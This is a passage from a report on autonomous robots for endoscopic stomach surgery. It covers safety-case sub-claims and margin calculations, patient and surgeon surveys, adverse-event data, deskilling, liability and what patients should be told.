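| Limits: a knife that stays at least 0.5 mm from the muscle does not perforate it | Heat measurements and microscopy on removed stomachs, then a week or more of follow-up in live animals | Heat damage varies with the current, the tissue and the time the knife stays in one place | None |
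| Sensing: the robot never overestimates the distance to the muscle by more than 1 mm | Comparison with ultrasound or with tissue sections under a microscope | Uncut tissue hides the muscle, and smoke and blood increase the error | None; the proof assumes this |
| Filter: the knife never comes closer to the muscle than the margin allows | The proof, tests of the code and its timing, and measurements of the arm under load | Cable stretch, slow updates, and states in which no safe command exists | Supports the step from the assumptions to the limit |
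| Fallback: the robot reaches a safe state when the image is unreliable or the filter has no solution | Deliberate faults on the bench and in animals | Stopping does not control bleeding, and a stationary knife may still be hot | Partial, if a proven backup controller exists |
| Supervision: the endoscopist notices errors that the robot misses and stops it in time | Tests in which endoscopists do not know when a fault will occur | Perforation can be faster than any human reaction | None |

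The filter's margin follows from the other claims. Suppose the filter aims to keep the estimated distance to the muscle above a margin m. The sensing claim allows an overestimate of 1 mm. Suppose also that the estimated distance may shrink up to 0.4 mm/s faster than the filter permits, because the arm lags and the tissue moves. With α = 2 per second, the result for a bounded disturbance lets the knife pass the margin by at most 0.4/2 = 0.2 mm. To leave the 0.5 mm that the first claim requires,

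m = 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 mm.

If the injected fluid has lifted the mucosa 4 mm off the muscle, the knife has 2.3 mm of that cushion to work in. The cushion shrinks as the fluid drains, and at 1.7 mm the knife has no room left, so the robot has to stop and ask for another injection. This threshold replaces the vague instruction to keep the tissue lifted with a number that the robot can check.

The margin in this calculation depends heavily on sensing error. The single-camera test on surgical images had a mean error of 3.4 mm. Using that instead of 1 mm raises the margin to 4.1 mm, which leaves no part of the cut permitted, and a real margin has to cover much more than the mean error. The test also measured the distance to a visible surface, but the robot needs the distance to a hidden one.

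The proof rules out only the case where every assumption holds and the filter still lets the knife come too close. Perforation could still happen in four other ways: the sensing error exceeds 1 mm, the arm or tissue moves more than assumed, the fallback fails when it is needed, or the stomach perforates even though the knife stayed far enough away. The chance of perforation is at most the sum of the chances of these four failures. If the company allots 0.25% to each, it needs about 1,750 independent cases without a failure for each of the four to show with 95% confidence that the total is at most 1%.

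That is far more than the roughly 300 operations that would support the top claim directly. But dividing the claim lets the company test sensing and cable stretch on removed stomachs and test benches, where a failure hurts nobody. It can also make those tests harder than a normal operation. The test conditions still have to resemble those in patients, including the blood and smoke.

Supervision lowers the total only for failures that develop slowly. At 1 mm/s, the knife covers the last 0.5 mm in half a second, much less than the takeover times that Levendovics and colleagues measured. The endoscopist has a more realistic chance of noticing slower problems, such as a shrinking cushion, a dirty lens or a robot following the wrong line.

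No research group has published evidence for all five sub-claims on one ESD robot. Kim and colleagues' simulated cut comes closest to supporting the filter claim, but it had no limit on depth. The sensing claim has the least support, and a better barrier function would not strengthen it.

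## What surgeons, hospitals and patients need before relying on automation

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a surgical robot. A hospital department then decides whether to use it, on which patients and under whose supervision, and each patient can refuse. Almost nobody has made these decisions about a robot that cuts soft tissue by itself, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys, the record of surgeon-controlled robots and endoscopists who use AI to find polyps.

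### Which tasks people would hand over

Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 patients who had recently had surgery at an American hospital. They found that 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation in which a robot did some of the work without the surgeon's direct control. Willingness fell from 43% or 46% (the paper gives both figures) for letting the robot control the instruments to 14% for letting it make decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Patients were also more willing to accept a robot for removing an appendix than for brain surgery. All of them expected the surgeon to be in the room.

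The 56% comes from 50 patients, so the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part, and the interviewers described the benefits of these robots before asking about them.

Many patients would let a robot move the instruments but not make the important decisions. A learned controller makes that division difficult, because a policy that moves the knife also determines where it cuts. A robot for endoscopic submucosal dissection (ESD) that follows a line approved by the endoscopist is closer to what these patients said they would accept.

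Surveys also use "semi-autonomous" to mean different things. In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that 1,221 American adults viewed semi-autonomous robots more favourably than autonomous ones. But their October 2020 questionnaire defined a semi-autonomous robot as one that guides the surgeon and never acts independently, so approval of it is not evidence of approval for a robot that makes a cut.

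Surveys of surgeons have mostly asked about AI that gives advice rather than AI that controls movement. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, showed 53 surgeons video of robotic operations and asked them to rate five kinds of AI guidance. Recognising anatomy scored highest for usefulness (4.57), followed by detecting risks (4.45), while guidance on decisions scored 3.51. About 79% of the surgeons had never used such a tool during an operation. In another survey, *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (2025), 20 of 55 surgeons most wanted AI navigation or guidance as a new robot function.

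*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026), a review, suggests first automating camera control and holding tissue out of the way, because these tasks are routine, burdensome and need little surgical judgement. In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (2026), a small interview study about an imagined gynaecological robot, clinicians wanted a doctor to supervise throughout. Neither paper shows which cuts or stitches surgeons would delegate.

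### Harm from surgeon-controlled robots

The FDA collects reports of suspected device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed 10,624 of these reports about surgical robots, from 2000 to 2013, in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016). The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, but about three-quarters concerned malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, electricity arced from an instrument in 10.5%, an instrument moved or switched on unintentionally in 8.6%, and video problems occurred in 2.6%.

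Harm during robotic surgery often has causes other than the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a review of 50 injuries and deaths in gynaecology, which attributed 14% to technical failures and 21% to operator error, and found no direct link to the robot in most of the rest. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* quotes a report of a patient who died after the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery. A learned controller that identifies tissue might prevent such a mistake, but it might also make the same mistake itself.

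These reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) divides 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025 by an estimated 15.9 million operations. Two other sources give different results. *AUA 2025* (Pham, 2025) summarises a conference talk based on Intuitive's records of 1.8 million operations in 2022. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pools 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. The table converts all the figures to events per 100,000 operations.

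| Source | Injuries | Switched to another technique | Abandoned or rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, FDA reports to 2013 | 83 (including deaths) | About 45 | About 15 |
| Hsieh and Huang, FDA reports from 2015 | 55 (plus 3 deaths) | 22 | 2 |
| Pham, manufacturer's records for 2022 | Not given | 50 | 70 |
| Paciotti and colleagues, pooled studies | 10 (caused by malfunctions) | 90 (caused by malfunctions) | Not given |

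Intuitive's records contain more than 30 times as many abandoned operations as the recent FDA reports. The two sources cover different years and robot models, and may define an abandoned operation differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most such events never reach the FDA's database. The FDA reports contain more injuries than Intuitive's records do, because they include injuries that no malfunction caused.

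Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, while injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant. Reports could have risen because people reported minor faults more diligently, even if the robots had not changed. Hsieh and Huang also found that injury reports were 29.9 times as frequent for the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single cut, as for the X and Xi models. The SP may well be riskier, but the difference could also arise because surgeons use it for a different mix of operations and new devices tend to attract more reports. Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow every operation from the start, which would also count the uneventful ones.

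### What a department should ask for

Suppose a department performs 60 ESDs a year, and a company offers it a robot that perforated the bowel or stomach in 2% of its trial cases. The department's own endoscopists caused three perforations last year, or 5%. Three in 60 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%, so these figures don't show that the robot is safer. If the true rates were 5% and 2%, a trial would need about 590 operations by each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would take the department about 20 years, so it has to pool its results with other hospitals.

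The department also has to compare similar patients. If the company excluded scarred tumours and the endoscopists treat many of them, the 5% and the 2% come from different kinds of operation. The company should list the organs, tumour sizes, degrees of scarring and endoscope models in its trials, and the department should group its own results by the same categories.

During the operation, the endoscopist needs to see which limits are active, how far the knife is from each, and whether the safety filter is changing the controller's commands. The most useful information might be the robot's estimate of where the muscle lies, shown with its uncertainty and the age of the image it is based on. Surgeons in the survey by Badaloni and colleagues rated this kind of anatomical information most highly. The estimate would also let the endoscopist check the assumption the filter's proof depends on,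 though only where there are visible clues to the hidden muscle.

Hospitals normally check clinicians' qualifications (credentialing) before letting them use a robot. For an automated function, *At the cutting edge* (2025) recommends training surgeons to recognise the machine's errors and take over, with a protocol for switching to manual or open surgery. Real malfunctions are too rare to provide enough practice. At the pooled rate found by Paciotti and colleagues, a malfunction would force a surgeon who does 100 robotic operations a year to switch technique about once in 11 years. A department could instead test each endoscopist with unannounced faults in simulated operations and require them to pass.

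The hospital also needs someone with authority over the software. George's *Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness* describes an imaginary hospital whose robot misidentifies tissue during an operation. Nobody recorded who had approved the automated function, and staff have no route for reporting the error to the company's engineers. George proposes a committee of clinical, technical, legical and financial staff that decides which automated functions to allow and approves updates that change the robot's behaviour. The proposal rests on organisational theory and has not been tested, but the lack of an approval record would hamper any investigation.

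For each automated action, the robot should store the software version, the camera image, the estimated distance to each limit, the nominal command and the filter's correction. It should also store who switched the function on and what the endoscopist did. Besides supporting investigations, such records can help staff prepare for common faults. In *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025) used operating-room recordings and service histories to find the da Vinci's most frequent faults, then wrote a checklist for dealing with them.

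Finally, the department should decide in advance when to stop using the robot. The rule can be simple for a mechanical fault. In a safety notice about a part that can work loose on the da Vinci X and Xi, Intuitive tells hospitals to stop using the affected arm until Intuitive staff have repaired it. But a fault in a learned policy affects every robot with that software, and may show up only as a slightly higher rate of injury.

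A department might suspend the robot if it causes two perforations in its first 20 operations. If the true perforation rate is 1%, this rule has only a 1.7% chance of suspending the robot needlessly. But if the true rate is 10%, there is still a 39% chance that the robot stays in use. The department should therefore also act on near misses, such as a knife that comes closer to the muscle than the margin allows, and suspend the automated function after any serious event that staff cannot explain from the recordings.

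### Loss of manual skill

An endoscopist who supervises a robot gets less practice at operating, but has to take over when the operation becomes difficult. Most of the direct evidence concerns a different skill, spotting polyps on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI detection came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI's introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

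The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Tired or hurried endoscopists might have missed more adenomas even if their skill had not changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of their 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

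| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. However, the confidence interval for the experienced group is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, so the Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. Some inexperienced endoscopists also did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results among endoscopists who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

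In all of these studies, AI helped with detection, but the endoscopist still steered the tube and removed the polyps. A robot that performed ESD would take away endoscopists' practice at cutting. Surgeon-controlled robots have already displaced some manual techniques. In *The preparedness of urologists to manage cardiopulmonary arrest during robot-assisted surgery* (2026), 48% of 50 urologists said they never use open surgery for prostate and kidney cancer. Some of them may once have been good at open surgery, but the survey did not test their skill.

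If three endoscopists share the department's 60 ESDs a year and the robot does 80% of them, each is left with four to do by hand. The department could reserve some ordinary cases for manual surgery, since endoscopists left with only the hardest ones would get poor practice and the worst results. An Irish survey, *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views regarding the practice and governance* (2025), asked staff how many robotic operations a surgeon needs each year to stay proficient. A hospital that automates some operations would also need a separate minimum for those done by hand.

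### Who is responsible for an injury

Many surgeons regard the robot's mistakes as their own. Merdin-Uygur, Ozturkcan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 staff at a Turkish hospital for *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership*. One surgeon reasoned that any mistake is the surgeon's fault because the robot does whatever the surgeon commands. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) similarly argues that surgeons remain responsible for their decisions when AI advises them.

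There are good reasons to hold the surgeon liable. The surgeon chooses the patient, decides to switch the function on and is best placed to notice trouble. Supervisors might also pay less attention if they bore no responsibility. But the Turkish surgeon's argument fails when a learned policy chooses the movement, and a supervisor cannot always stop a bad cut in time. Critics call a person who takes the blame for a machine in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

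The case for holding a hospital responsible is strongest when the hospital controlled the cause of the harm. It buys and maintains the robot, trains the staff and decides which updates to install. It can also carry insurance more easily than one surgeon can. But a hospital cannot inspect a neural network for dangerous responses, so it has to rely largely on the maker's evidence.

The manufacturer trained the policy, chose the safety margins and can correct a fault in every robot at once, so making it pay for injuries gives it a reason to find faults early. Manufacturers reply that they do not choose the patients or run the operating room, and that heavy liability could keep a robot off the market even if it injured fewer people than surgeons do.

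The law may not assign costs in line with these arguments. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a device's maker from most state-law claims that the device was unsafe, though patients can still sue over violations of FDA requirements. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally lack this protection. If a robot needs premarket approval because of its autonomy, its maker will face a stricter review, but injured patients may have to bring more of their claims against the surgeon and hospital. The European Union has moved towards holding makers liable. Its revised product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence.

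It would be sensible to assign liability to whoever controlled the cause of the injury. If the robot misjudged the distance to the muscle in a patient within its approved use, the maker should pay. If the hospital had connected a camera that the maker had not approved, the hospital should pay. If the endoscopist had used the robot on a scarred tumour despite a clear exclusion, the endoscopist would bear much of the responsibility. All three cases could produce the same hole in the stomach, and without the robot's recordings a court might be unable to tell which had occurred.

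### What patients should be told

Patients may misunderstand even today's robots. In *Robotic-assisted surgery in Egypt* (2025), 13.2% of 539 patients thought that the robot operates while a surgeon stands by. Medical publications can add to the confusion. Jacobs (2026) writes in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* that robots have removed gallbladders autonomously, but does not mention that the best-known demonstration covered only part of the operation and used organs from dead pigs.

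Jacobs wants patients to know who or what is operating, what the risks are and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Wu and colleagues interviewed patients, who chose what they wanted to know from a list of 18 topics. Nearly all (98%) chose how the surgeon would use the robot, 88% chose the risk of unexpected complications and 86% chose the team's experience. Three-quarters wanted to know whether the company would use their data to train the robot.

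For the ESD robot, the endoscopist should tell the patient which steps the robot performs by itself and who will be watching. "No perforations so far" is misleading without the number of operations. After 60 operations without a perforation, the endoscopist could say that the true risk might still be as high as about 1 in 20. Seventy percent of the patients also wanted to know how many times the robot had done the operation. That number should include only operations with the current version of the control policy.

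Patients in the study also wanted the option to refuse the robot. A department can offer that option only if it still has an endoscopist who regularly performs ESD by hand, or can refer the patient to one.
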